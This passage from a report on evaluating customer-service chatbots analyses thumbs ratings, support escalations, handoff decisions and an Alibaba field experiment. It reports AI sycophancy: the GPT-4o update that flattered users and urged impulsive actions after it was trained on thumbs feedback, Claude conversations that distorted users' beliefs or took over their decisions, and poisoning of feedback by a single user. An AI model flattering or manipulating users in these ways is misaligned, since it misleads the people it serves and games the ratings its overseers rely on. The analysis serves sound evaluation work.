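| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality, in relative terms. Participants often called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair", so many of them apparently didn't realise that it was taking their side. They were also about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Repeat use may therefore be a poor check on thumbs ratings, because both measures would favour the sycophantic model.

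Tone had much less effect than agreement. Warm, informal replies did not get measurably better quality ratings than neutral ones. But the same AI-written text scored 0.64 points higher in quality when the researchers said a person had written it. A company that compares its bot's ratings with those of its human staff should therefore expect the staff to have an advantage even when the replies are identical.

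The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so the contrast was probably sharper than the difference between two versions of one product. Participants also filled in a survey instead of clicking a button, and half a point on a seven-point scale doesn't convert into a number of thumbs-ups. Still, the effect went in the same direction in all three experiments, including the one about people's own conflicts.

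### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a main ChatGPT model at the time, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data.

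OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable responses. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. This account gives reason to suspect the thumbs signal but does not show how much that signal contributed.

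Before release, OpenAI's results on its standard test sets had looked fine, and users seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test that measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some of the expert testers who try out each model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy directly.

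OpenAI chose to trust the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. The company watched early usage and internal signals over the weekend, including user feedback, and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began fully restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

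The company then changed its review process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Hands-on testing gets more weight in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some releases may go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

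In this episode, thumbs ratings helped both to train the model and to judge the result. If users give agreeable answers higher ratings, training on those ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in any test based on ratings. An operator who trains on ratings needs a different measure to tell whether the training worked.

### Ratings of Claude conversations that may have misled the user

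OpenAI's account covers one update, while Sharma, McCain and colleagues followed ratings of Claude over about a year and found high approval for conversations that may have harmed the user. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms. A conversation may distort the user's beliefs, as when Claude agrees that someone's colleagues are conspiring against him. It may replace the user's value judgements, as when Claude declares a partner "toxic". Or it may take over a personal decision, as when Claude writes a romantic message that the user sends word for word.

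Claude Opus 4.5 graded each conversation for each form, from none to severe. In a comparison with human grades, more than 95% of its grades were within one level. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than the 79.8% average for all rated conversations. The researchers found consistent patterns across subject areas.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Some users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgements and later wrote things like "I should have listened to my intuition". The thumbs-up share in these cases was well below average. Other users seemed to have adopted a false belief, writing things like "you've opened my eyes", and their ratings were above average. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, ratings were above average even when users seemed to have acted on the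 belief.

The contrast suggests that people mark an answer down only after they discover the harm. The headphones customer would probably have changed her rating on day 45. But the method partly produces this contrast. The researchers identified many people in the first group by their expressions of regret, and identified the second group partly by expressions of enthusiasm. People who write that they regret taking advice are likely to rate it badly, while enthusiasm goes with good ratings. The result for disempowerment potential is less circular, though some of the criteria refer to how much the user trusts Claude, and trusting users may give higher ratings.

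The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, and that people who leave ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. They also note that the study mostly measures the potential for harm, since one conversation seldom shows what happened afterwards, and that it covers only Claude's consumer users. They conclude only that if users noticed disempowering behaviour and disliked it, their ratings should reflect that, and they don't.

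An overall score would hide such a pattern. In ordinary Claude traffic, severe distortion of beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Even if flagged conversations supplied 5% of all ratings and 90% of those were thumbs-up, removing them would lower the overall score by about half a point. To find the pattern, the operator would have to look at the ratings of sensitive conversations separately and have people read some of the conversations that got a thumbs-up.

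A more carefully built measure of preference may be less biased than raw clicks. The same researchers tested a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would prefer them, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies in each of 360 invented conversations designed to tempt the assistant. Its choices were disempowering about as often as the replies it had to choose from. The model therefore did not favour disempowering replies as clearly as the thumbs data would suggest, but it did not avoid them.

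### Ratings cast in bad faith

Some users rate answers insincerely, to punish a company, promote a competitor or see what happens. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that a single ordinary user's votes can change what a model trained on user feedback tells all its users.

An operator that uses ratings only for evaluation avoids that risk, but its scores are still easy to distort because they are based on so few ratings. The shop in the earlier example received 10 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs in a week, a positive share of 33%. One angry customer could lower that to 25% by adding ten thumbs-downs. The operator can limit such distortion by counting at most one rating per account per day and by checking whether a sudden change comes from a handful of accounts.

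### Why a thumbs-down is better evidence than a thumbs-up

In its account of the failed update, OpenAI says that its thumbs signal is often useful and that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This makes sense because a user can tell that an answer is wrong by spotting a single fault, such as a crash or a wrong name, but would have to check the whole answer to know that it is right.

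The two invented bots show how large the difference can be.

| | Chance that an answer is wrong | After a thumbs-down | After a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 20% | 56% | 12% |
| Version B | 25% | 46% | 22% |

For both versions, an answer with a thumbs-down is far more likely than average to contain a mistake. A thumbs-up on version B hardly changes the odds of a mistake, because customers approve of most of its mistakes. A thumbs-down is a weaker sign of a mistake where the bot often has to give correct but unwelcome answers, because customers will reject many of those too.

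Rork's experience fits the same reasoning. Kryzhanouski reports that people whose apps crashed would reliably click dislike, while those whose apps worked often didn't bother to click like. Rork concluded that votes measured frustration better than satisfaction. This skew is a serious flaw in an overall score, but it helps a team looking for broken apps. The pattern isn't universal, since Claude's ratings are mostly positive.

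Ratings can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic lists this as a strength of user feedback in its guide to evaluations, along with the real example that comes with each report. It recommends sorting through feedback constantly and reading a sample of conversations every week. Reviewers who work this way use a thumbs-down to find answers to check, then decide for themselves whether each answer was wrong.

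Language models can't yet replace users in giving this feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 500 hard questions with answers from OpenAI's o3 model, and had another model plant faults in the answers, such as a reversed cause and effect, a missing essential detail, a wrong name or an inverted condition. A large and a small model then tried to improve each faulty answer, once with a simulated user's comment and once without. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 real complaints from logged conversations.

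Next, they took the cases where only the revision made with the comment had fixed the fault, and asked a stronger LLM to judge which revision was better. The last column shows how often the judge chose the one that worked.

| Faults | Model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted | Small | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
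| From real complaints | Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| From real complaints | Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

In the remaining cases, the judge preferred the answer that still had the fault or called a tie. The judge often failed to detect the problems that the large model could not fix without help, so an operator who relied on the judge alone would miss many of them.

The figures for planted faults are more reliable than those for real complaints. A model judged whether each fault had been fixed, and its judgments agreed well with human annotators' on the planted faults (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly on the real complaints (0.24).

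The real complaints in this test were written messages, and in many of them users explained what was wrong. A thumbs-down alone gives no reason, and Anthropic notes that users rarely explain why something failed, so the reviewer has to read the conversation from the beginning, with the relevant policy and records at hand, to work out what the user objected to.

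## How a support escalation arises and what it shows

After a thumbs-down, a reviewer has to work out what the user objected to, whereas a support agent handling an escalation has to identify the problem to deal with it, and usually writes it down. Escalations are therefore some of the best-documented evidence an operator has. But users and chat systems escalate for many reasons, several of which have nothing to do with a bad answer.

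### The routes to a person

Many escalations begin when the user asks for a person. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, reproduce a conversation from the Chinese shopping site Taobao in which the bot gives three similar answers about a promotion. The customer writes that they don't understand how to order, and the bot tells them to type "manual" if they are still stuck. A person takes over only after the customer asks, "Is any human here?" The researchers labeled the conversation as needing a person from the third answer, five messages earlier. A request like this suggests a problem with the bot's earlier replies, unlike a request in the user's first message, which shows only that the user wanted a person.

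Some systems don't grant every request for a human agent. The customer-service agent in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) keeps track of these requests and of its own clarifying questions, and a fixed rule then determines whether a transfer is appropriate. The tracking resets when the customer changes the subject. Operators of such systems should log requests separately from handoffs, because a count of handoffs would miss denied requests, which may be the clearest sign of trouble in a conversation.

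The system can also start a handoff because the request seems to be beyond it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats this as a choice between two costs. If the model acts on its own answer and is wrong, the operator pays for the error. If it passes the case on, the operator pays for a person's time. When p is the chance that the model's answer is right, passing the case on is cheaper if

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of a person's time.

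If an error costs $40 and a support agent's time costs $4 per case, the model should keep a case only if its answer is at least 90% likely to be right. A model that estimates its accuracy at 95% when it is really 80% will keep cases that cost an average of $8 each in errors. The study found that some models overestimate their accuracy and others underestimate it, and that the direction varies with the model and the subject. A handoff of this kind may therefore result from a missing tool, a gap in the help pages, or the model having too little confidence in a correct answer.

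A monitoring program may trigger the handoff when it detects frustration. The cause is usually in earlier turns, so the reviewer has to read back from the point of transfer. The bot may have done nothing wrong, since a customer whose parcel is late can be angry with the courier.

In some contact centres, staff watch live chats and step in on their own judgement. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) studied such interventions in a field experiment at Alibaba and distinguished them from handoffs triggered by requests the AI couldn't handle or by detected frustration. An intervention means that an experienced person saw the chat going badly. The number of interventions also depends on how many people are watching, so it can fall just because a shift is short-staffed.

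A company's policy may require a transfer to a human agent even when the bot could have handled the request. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Airbnb's support assistant, which always sends identity checks and other safety-sensitive matters to staff. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a bot at the British bank NatWest that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. The bot directs customers who show signs of vulnerability to another channel, such as a direct line to a specialist team. These handoffs are not evidence about the quality of the bot's answers, though a reviewer can still check whether the transfer came soon enough.

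A user may also open a ticket after the chat has ended, as the headphones customer did on day 45. She had acted on the bot's answer and found out it was wrong, so her ticket is strong evidence of an error. Other late tickets have little to do with the chat, such as when the bot gave the right return address but the courier lost the parcel. To tell these apart, the operator needs an account or order number that connects the ticket to the conversation.

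Finally, support staff may pass the case to engineers. Montgomery, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, describe four levels of support at IBM. Level 0 staff check that the customer owns the product and open the ticket. Level 1 staff help with basic mistakes, and level 2 staff are experts on the product. Level 3 staff, often the product's own developers working in rotation, handle bugs. The level a ticket reaches roughly indicates the source of the problem, which is generally the customer at level 2 and the product at level 3. With a chat system, the engineers may find the fault in a help page, a tool or the model's instructions, and one correction can fix the problem in many conversations.

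### What a resolved ticket adds

The headphones ticket contains four things that no click could have supplied.

| Part of the ticket | In the headphones case | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's account | The shop refused a return that the bot had said was allowed, and a screenshot proves it | What the user relied on and what it cost her |
| A second person's diagnosis | The agent compares the answer with the policy and finds an outdated help page | That the bot was wrong, and why |
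| The action taken | The agent reports the page to the team that runs the bot | What needed fixing |
| The outcome | The shop's final decision on the headphones | Whether the customer's problem was solved |

The diagnosis matters most, because the support agent, unlike the customer, had the policy and the log side by side.

Tickets also show how a problem developed. An IBM ticket logs each email, phone call and change of severity. Customers set the severity, from 4 for the mildest problems to 1 for the worst, and can change it at any time. A reviewer can see, for example, that a customer raised the severity of a problem from 3 to 1 after a week without a reply, which suggests that the delay made matters worse.

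A ticket still needs careful reading. Suppose the shop takes the headphones back out of goodwill. The record shows a return accepted on day 45, and a reviewer who looks only at that might conclude that the bot's 60-day return window was correct. An agent may also solve the customer's problem without asking why the bot failed, because the agent's job is to close the ticket. Someone then has to compare the bot's answer with the policy to find out what went wrong.

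### Escalations without a failure

If an operator counts every escalation as a failure, its bot will score worse for following the rules. NatWest's bot, for example, must hand over vulnerable customers however well it performs. It also hands over customers who say they want to end the conversation, who may be dissatisfied or may just prefer the telephone.

Customers who want a person from the start cause a similar problem. If 30 of a shop's 100 weekly handoffs come from people whose first message was "agent", the bot had no chance to help those 30. An operator that records the turn on which each request came can set these handoffs aside. The operator should first check whether the same people had used the bot in the previous few days, since someone the bot failed to help on Monday may ask for a person immediately on Wednesday.

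A needless handoff is a different kind of failure, because the bot transfers a problem it could have resolved. Its replies before the handoff may all be accurate, so a reviewer who checks only their facts would miss the mistaken decision to transfer.

### Failures without an escalation

Many failures never reach support staff because some users don't notice the error, and others give up or can't find out how to contact anyone. The headphones customer wouldn't have noticed the error if she had liked the headphones and kept them.

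Arizona State University (2020) concluded from an internet survey of 1,026 people that complaining takes effort and often achieves little. The survey was the ninth in a series that repeats questions from a 1976 White House study. According to Tampa Free Press' *Customer Rage Hits Historic Peak As Service Quality Plummets*, 77% of American customers in the 2025 survey had experienced a problem with a product or service in the past year, up from 66% in 2020 and 32% in 1976. Of those surveyed, 68% said that their recent attempts to complain had taken high or very high effort.

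Support tickets are self-selected, as ratings are, and people who complain differ from people who don't. A university's summary, *2020 Customer Rage Study* (2020), reports that dissatisfied customers who complained were 22 percentage points less loyal to the brand than those who stayed silent. In the 1970s, complainers were the more loyal group. Complaining may itself have caused part of the gap, since loyalty rose only when the company resolved the complaint satisfactorily.

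These surveys cover everything from airlines to washing machines, so a complaint rate from them would not apply to a particular bot. The rate also depends on how much the customer stands to lose. A customer who is refused a $200 refund has more reason to open a ticket than one who got the wrong opening hours. Tickets therefore over-represent expensive problems. This may suit an operator that wants to fix those first, but it distorts any estimate of how often the bot fails.

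An operator can estimate what share of its chatbot's failures escalate by having reviewers read a random sample of the conversations that didn't escalate. Suppose a shop's bot has 1,000 conversations a week and 100 of them escalate, 40 of which are failures. Reviewers read 300 of the other 900 and find 20 more failures, which suggests about 60 in all 900. The bot then fails about 100 times a week, and 40 of those failures escalate. Reviewers can still miss errors like the one about the headphones unless they check each answer against the policy.

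### What IBM's tickets show about the records

IBM's records are a good test of how far an operator can trust escalation data because they are so extensive. Montgomery and Damian (2019), in *What do Support Analysts Know about Their Customers?*, obtained more than 2.5 million support tickets from 127,000 customers in 152 countries. They wanted to predict which tickets would become a "critical situation", IBM's term for a case that an unhappy customer takes to management. A person is already handling the problem by then, so a critical situation is a further step after the escalations described above.

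Critical situations are rare, at about one ticket in 250. Customers can open one for any reason, but they most likely do so to speed things up when money or business is at stake. Critical situations therefore reflect urgency and the customer's willingness to push, as well as the quality of the support.

The researchers spent two months observing support staff at one IBM site and interviewed staff there and elsewhere about how they recognised early signs of trouble. The researchers turned the answers into inputs for a prediction model, such as the number of days since the ticket was opened and how many critical situations the same customer already had. The later study, done with more colleagues, added inputs and changed the learning method. In the table, recall and precision refer to predictions of critical situations, not to failures of a chat system.

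| Model | Recall | Precision | Tickets that staff no longer had to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ticket fields only | 79.0% | 1.5% | 80.9% |
| First set of inputs | 79.9% | 1.7% | 80.8% |
| First set, new learning method | 85.1% | 2.2% | 85.2% |
| Full set, new learning method | 87.4% | 2.8% | 88.2% |

The best model flagged about 299,000 tickets, of which 8,331 became critical. Staff would have to watch 36 flagged tickets to catch one critical situation, compared with 267 if they watched every ticket. IBM accepted the false alarms because it preferred them to missed cases.

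The recall figures probably overstate how much warning staff would get. The researchers tested the model on each ticket as it stood just before it became critical or closed. A model that detects an escalation at that point may not detect it a week earlier, when staff could still prevent it.

The model's most important inputs were how long the ticket had been open and how many entries it had. Almost none of its inputs described the fault in the product. If a ticket's age and number of entries predict which customers go to management, records of critical situations partly reflect slow handling. An operator that used these records to find its worst product faults would also find many ordinary faults that support had handled badly.

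The labels were often wrong. When Montgomery and colleagues reviewed ten memorable critical situations with IBM staff, they found that the model had correctly rated three of them as low risk. When one of a customer's tickets became critical, IBM commonly marked all of that customer's open tickets as critical, even though the others had caused no trouble. The researchers could not reliably separate the tickets that caused a critical situation from these "cascade" tickets. When they kept only the critical situations that involved a single ticket, about 3,500 were left, or 35% of the original number. Recall on these was 85.4%, so the wrong labels had little effect on the predictions. They would be a bigger problem for someone choosing tickets as examples of failure, who might pick one in which nothing had gone wrong.

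Large customers also accounted for five of the ten reviewed tickets. Each had more than 200 closed tickets, compared with an average of about 20, and the model had flagged all five tickets as soon as they were opened. It had learned that customers with a long history tend to escalate. The researchers responded by adding inputs that covered only the last 12 to 48 weeks. An operator that uses tickets to evaluate a chat system can limit the same problem by taking only a few per customer. Otherwise, its test set may mostly reflect how two or three large customers use the product.

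Chat operators can expect similar flaws in their own records. An agent who must choose a reason from a menu before closing a ticket may pick the closest match, so a ticket marked "customer requested agent" may come from a chat in which the bot gave three wrong answers. Tickets also arrive late. The headphones ticket from day 45 is about an answer the bot gave on day 0, and the shop may have replaced the model since then. Unless the log records which version gave the answer, the shop may blame the new one.

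### Why a falling escalation rate is ambiguous

Operators want fewer escalations, but the rate can fall either because the bot is solving more problems or because users who need a person don't reach one. The second case, under-escalation, can happen when the bot stops offering a transfer to a person or the operator moves the contact button somewhere hard to find.

Airbnb's assistant shows why it matters what an operator counts as an escalation. In the old version, one large model chose what to do and also wrote the reply, so it could offer a human agent in a reply without having decided to transfer the user. In the new version, a large model makes the decisions and a smaller one writes the replies. To transfer a user, the large model has to call an escalation tool and give a reason code. The smaller model can't offer a human agent on its own.

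Airbnb compared the two versions in a live test with 1,328 users on the old one and 1,346 on the new.

| Measure | Old version | New version | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that transferred the user after a request | 5.60% | 3.08% | −4.1 to −0.9 points |
| Replies that offered to connect the user to a person | 9.56% | 2.49% | −8.1 to −5.8 points |
| Handoffs that took place | 8.56% | 8.20% | Not given |

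Escalation fell by three quarters on the second measure but barely changed on the third, the handoff rate. Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb conclude that the new assistant mentions escalation less often without preventing users from reaching a person. They treat the steady handoff rate as evidence against under-escalation.

The steady handoff rate is fairly good evidence that users who wanted a person could still reach one, but it doesn't cover users who needed a person and didn't ask. The total could also have stayed steady because some necessary handoffs were lost while a similar number of needless ones were added. The test was also small. If the handoff rate is a share of users, the margin of error on the change is about two percentage points either way, so the true rate could have fallen by more than a quarter.

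A longer comparison, with about 139,000 sessions per version, found that the share of sessions in which users solved their own problem rose by about 1.8 percentage points, while escalations fell by about 1.7. These two figures largely measure the same thing if Airbnb, like Nubank, counts a problem as self-solved when the user never asks for a person.

Reason codes help an operator monitor this. If the number of handoffs coded as safety issues halves in a month while traffic stays the same, something is probably wrong. Airbnb can break its handoffs down by type of risk and by language. However, reason codes don't capture handoffs that should have happened but didn't.

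Airbnb therefore has other protections. Separate detectors send safety-sensitive content to staff whatever the main model decides, and Airbnb sets the safety detector to accept more false alarms so that it misses fewer cases. Users can ask for a person at any turn. After the chat, Airbnb reviews flagged conversations and follows up on them through an outreach programme. Airbnb still can't estimate precisely how often it misses each sensitive type, because every type except general safety appears in well under 0.1% of turns.

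As a more direct check, 28 human annotators reviewed 1,173 conversations with the new assistant before its wider release. The assistant's most common errors included missing reasons to escalate. Airbnb held back one development version that passed its checks for correctness and for sticking to its sources but failed an internal risk check.

The researchers note that a problem with check-in or access to a property can need a person even when a help article covers it. A guest locked out at midnight may get an accurate article and still be in danger. These problems also made up 12.9% of the conversations in which the old version had offered a person and the new one resolved the matter without escalating. Many of those offers were no doubt unnecessary, but an operator should still check for under-escalation by having people read the check-in and access conversations that the bot kept.

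### Warranted and actual handoffs

To tell good reductions in escalations from bad ones, an operator has to check whether each conversation needed a human agent and whether one took over. There are four possible combinations.

| | A person took over | The bot kept the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| A person was needed | Correct handoff | Under-escalation |
| No person was needed | Needless handoff | Correctly kept |

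Handoff precision is the share of handoffs that were needed, and handoff recall is the share of conversations needing a person that reached one. Both are calculated like the precision and recall of a feedback channel, but they measure how well the bot decides when to transfer a conversation.

Suppose the shop's bot has 1,000 conversations a week, 80 of which need a person. The shop tries two changes, and each cuts handoffs from 100 to 70.

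| | Before | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct handoffs | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Needless handoffs | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Under-escalations | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Correctly kept | 880 | 910 | 880 |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Handoff precision | 60% | 86% | 43% |
| Handoff recall | 75% | 75% | 38% |
| All decisions correct | 94% | 97% | 91% |

Both changes produce the same escalation rate, although change A removes needless transfers and change B leaves 30 more customers without the transfer they needed. The share of correct decisions differs between the two, but it is high even for change B because most conversations don't need a person. A bot that never transferred anyone would be right 92% of the time. Airbnb reports a combined score of this sort, with 97.3% of escalation decisions correct in the new version and 96.3% in the old, so the score can't show how many necessary transfers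 either version missed.

NatWest reports precision and recall separately. Atreya and colleagues found that both were above 90% in all the main handoff situations. They measured this with trigger phrases, which real customers may not use. Someone under pressure from a scammer may give only an odd hint, so recall in live chats could be lower.

Precision also depends on the share of test conversations that need a handoff. Suppose half of them do, and the bot scores 90% on both precision and recall. It then wrongly transfers 10% of the customers who don't need a person. If only 50 in 1,000 live customers need one, the same bot makes 45 correct handoffs and 95 needless ones, and its precision falls to 32%. An operator should therefore measure precision on ordinary traffic, or at least adjust the test result for the share of live customers who need a handoff.

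Someone also has to decide which conversations needed a person. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) uses a rule that requires little judgment. Escalation is warranted when a user raises the same unresolved request at least three times, even if the wording changes. A message that adds new information or a new question doesn't count. For each of the dataset's 371 customer-support dialogues, a grader must say whether the bot escalated exactly when the rule required it.

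Even this rule is hard for a language model to apply. A small model given only the rule was right 56% of the time. Stronger models then broke the policy into narrow questions, with ordinary code to combine the answers. With this method the same small model reached 82%, and another model running the resulting program reached 91%. GPT-5.5 scored 89% by reasoning at length about the whole rule. An operator could use such a grader to search for under-escalations, but people would need to check what it found. The test also counts a needless handoff and a missed one as the same error, so the operator would have to record which one occurred.

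Vaguer standards produce more disagreement. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 500 support scenarios that the company Dialpad built from real workflows. A conversation that ended in a transfer could pass only if the transfer was appropriate. Simple rules could check whether the bot had called the required tools and whether the conversation had ended, but not whether a transfer was appropriate. One small model passed the rule-based checks 86.8% of the time but satisfied the LLM judges only 10.8%.

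The five LLM judges often disagreed. On whether a whole conversation passed, their average kappa was 0.52, and the pass rate for the best model ranged from 34% to 59% depending on the judge. Human experts can agree more closely when the criteria are concrete. The Taobao experts marked each message at which a conversation needed a person, counting explicit requests, unsatisfactory answers, negative emotion and some repetitions. Their kappa was 0.92 for conversations about clothing and 0.89 for make-up. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but an operator that wants consistent labels would benefit from writing down its reasons for a handoff before labelling starts.

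### Early and late handoffs

A handoff can be correct and still come too late. Ordinary scoring ignores this, because it treats a transfer one message early as completely wrong. Liu and colleagues proposed a score that gives partial credit. In its simplest form, a handoff d messages away from the right point scores

exp(−d² / 2T²),

where T is the number of messages the operator is willing to tolerate. If a person was needed at the sixth message and the bot hands over at the fifth, the score is 0.61 for T = 1 and 0.88 for T = 2. A further setting lets the operator penalise late handoffs more than early ones if it cares more about customers' patience than about staff time, or the reverse.

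The best model in that 2020 study had F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 67% and 69% on the two sets of conversations. Its timing scores were 73% and 72% when predictions could be off by one message, and 86% and 84% when they could be off by three. Many of its apparent errors were therefore only a few messages early or late. Current models may well do better, but it still matters to an operator whether a bot misses trouble altogether or notices it a little late.

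In *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2021) compared similar labels, which mark where a conversation needed a person, with customers' satisfaction ratings. Conversations that needed a person late tended to have lower ratings. The researchers suggest that a customer who is unhappy near the end has little chance to recover before rating the service. Because the labels don't show when a person took over, the result doesn't prove that earlier transfers would have raised the ratings. To test that, an operator would have to vary the timing of handoffs at random and log the turn at which each one happened.

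## An experiment that recorded ratings, escalations and repeat contacts together

In August 2024, Alibaba ran an experiment in which it gave some of its customer-service workers an AI system that could run whole chats by itself. For each chat, the company's logs show whether a person took over, how the customer rated the service (if at all) and whether the customer came back about the same problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* compares the three, though Alibaba did not vary the timing of handoffs at random.

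### How the experiment worked

The experiment took place on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Alibaba picked 647 workers at random and used their employee numbers to assign 302 to the AI system and 345 to a control group. From 1 to 14 August, all the workers handled their chats themselves. From 15 to 31 August, the AI handled the treated workers' "eligible" chats, which were about standardised problems. The treated workers supervised those chats and handled the rest themselves, while the control group carried on as before.

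A worker could take over an AI chat at any time. Two programs also monitored each chat, one for signs of frustration and one for requests beyond the AI's abilities, and transferred it to the worker if they found either.

The data cover 680,676 chats. Taobao invited customers to rate each chat from 1 to 5, and they rated 115,243 of them (17%), with an average rating of 3.57. Within seven days, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact.

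The researchers estimated the AI's effect by comparing how each group's results changed between the two periods. Suppose the treated workers' average rating fell from 3.5 to 3.2 while the control group's rose from 3.5 to 3.6. The estimated effect would be −0.4, because without the AI the treated workers' ratings would presumably have risen by 0.1 too. The researchers used daily averages for each worker and adjusted for the previous day's workload and mix of customers.

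### Lower ratings without a clear change in repeat contacts

| Chats | Share of all chats | Effect on rating | Effect on repeat contacts | Effect on duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for the AI | 5.8% | −0.412 | +2.3 points (not significant) | −15% |
| Not eligible | 94.2% | +0.091 | +0.2 points (not significant) | −2% |
| All | 100% | +0.055 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) | −3% |

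In eligible chats, ratings fell by 0.412 points, but repeat contacts did not change significantly. An operator would have concluded from the ratings alone that the AI was solving far fewer problems, but would have seen little wrong in the repeat contacts alone.

The result for repeat contacts is less certain than the one for ratings. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis with hourly instead of daily averages, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. The AI may therefore have left slightly more problems unsolved.

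The average rating for all chats would have hidden the loss, because so few chats were eligible. Ratings for ineligible chats rose, although the AI didn't handle them. With less to do, treated workers switched away from these chats less often and gave them more attention. Pay may have contributed, since workers earned a quality bonus on ineligible chats but were paid by volume for eligible ones. When an operator compares its bot's ratings with those of human staff on the same team, the bot may have changed the staff's ratings too.

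### Four kinds of AI chat

To find the source of the loss, the researchers sorted the AI's chats by whether and why a person took over. They then paired each AI chat with a similar one that a control worker handled from start to finish. The matching used twelve variables, including the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, and the worker's earlier record. This left 11,069 pairs.

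| AI chats | Share | Effect on rating | Effect on repeat contacts | Effect on duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation (request beyond the AI's abilities) | 44.1% | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) | +21% |
| Emotional escalation (frustration or doubt) | 8.6% | −0.928 | +6.0 points | +50% |
| Human-initiated takeover | 12.3% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | +10% |
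| No escalation | 35.0% | −0.858 | −0.6 points (not significant) | −48% |

The durations in both tables are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates. The paper reports those estimates directly as percentages, which makes little difference for small effects but gives a fall of 64.6% instead of 48% for chats with no escalation.

These comparisons are weaker than the randomised one. Matching made the two chats in a pair alike at the start, but the groups depend on what happened later. An AI chat is in the emotional group because the customer became frustrated. Its human-handled match began the same way, but that customer may have stayed calm. Some of the difference in ratings would then exist because frustrated customers give low scores.

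Still, the four rating effects, weighted by the groups' shares, average −0.45, close to the randomised result of −0.41 for all eligible chats. About two thirds of the drop in ratings comes from chats with no escalation, so an operator that reviewed only escalated chats would have missed most of it.

The size of the effects may not carry over to other systems. Alibaba had developed this one only three months before the experiment. Nearly three quarters of the chats it finished alone were about payments, and only 3% were about after-sales problems, which make up almost half of Taobao's chats. The need for human help might be lower with a newer model and higher with harder problems.

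### Ratings after a person has taken over

The AI did not finish any of the 4,879 chats in the technical group, yet customers rated them about as highly as chats that a person had handled throughout (margin of error about ±0.17 points). Customers rate a chat when it ends, and by then a worker had usually done what the AI could not. Apart from the handoff, the only clear sign of the AI's difficulty was that the chats took longer.

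The paper reproduces a chat that shows how this can happen. A customer who had paid 653 complained about getting only 598 back. The AI misread the question at first, then replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee and returned the rest, and the customer thanked the worker twice. If the customer had then given five stars, the chat would have been logged with a top rating even though the AI had given a wrong answer.

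Such a chat counts as a failure if the operator is evaluating only the AI. The service as a whole still succeeded, though it took longer.

Rescues can also distort a comparison of two versions. Suppose customers give an average rating of 2.8 to chats that a bot finishes alone and 3.6 to chats that a person finishes. If the bot hands over 20% of its chats, the overall average is 2.96. If a new version hands over 60%, the average rises to 3.28, although the bot's own replies are no better. The operator can avoid this distortion by reporting the two kinds of chat separately, along with the share that a person finished.

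### Low ratings for chats the AI finished alone

Customers whose AI chats were not escalated gave ratings 0.858 points lower than customers in matched human chats, but they were no more likely to contact support again. The researchers conclude that the AI's style of communication probably caused the lower ratings, since the AI seemed to resolve problems about as often as people did. The AI chats were also about half as long as the human ones, and some customers may have found them abrupt.

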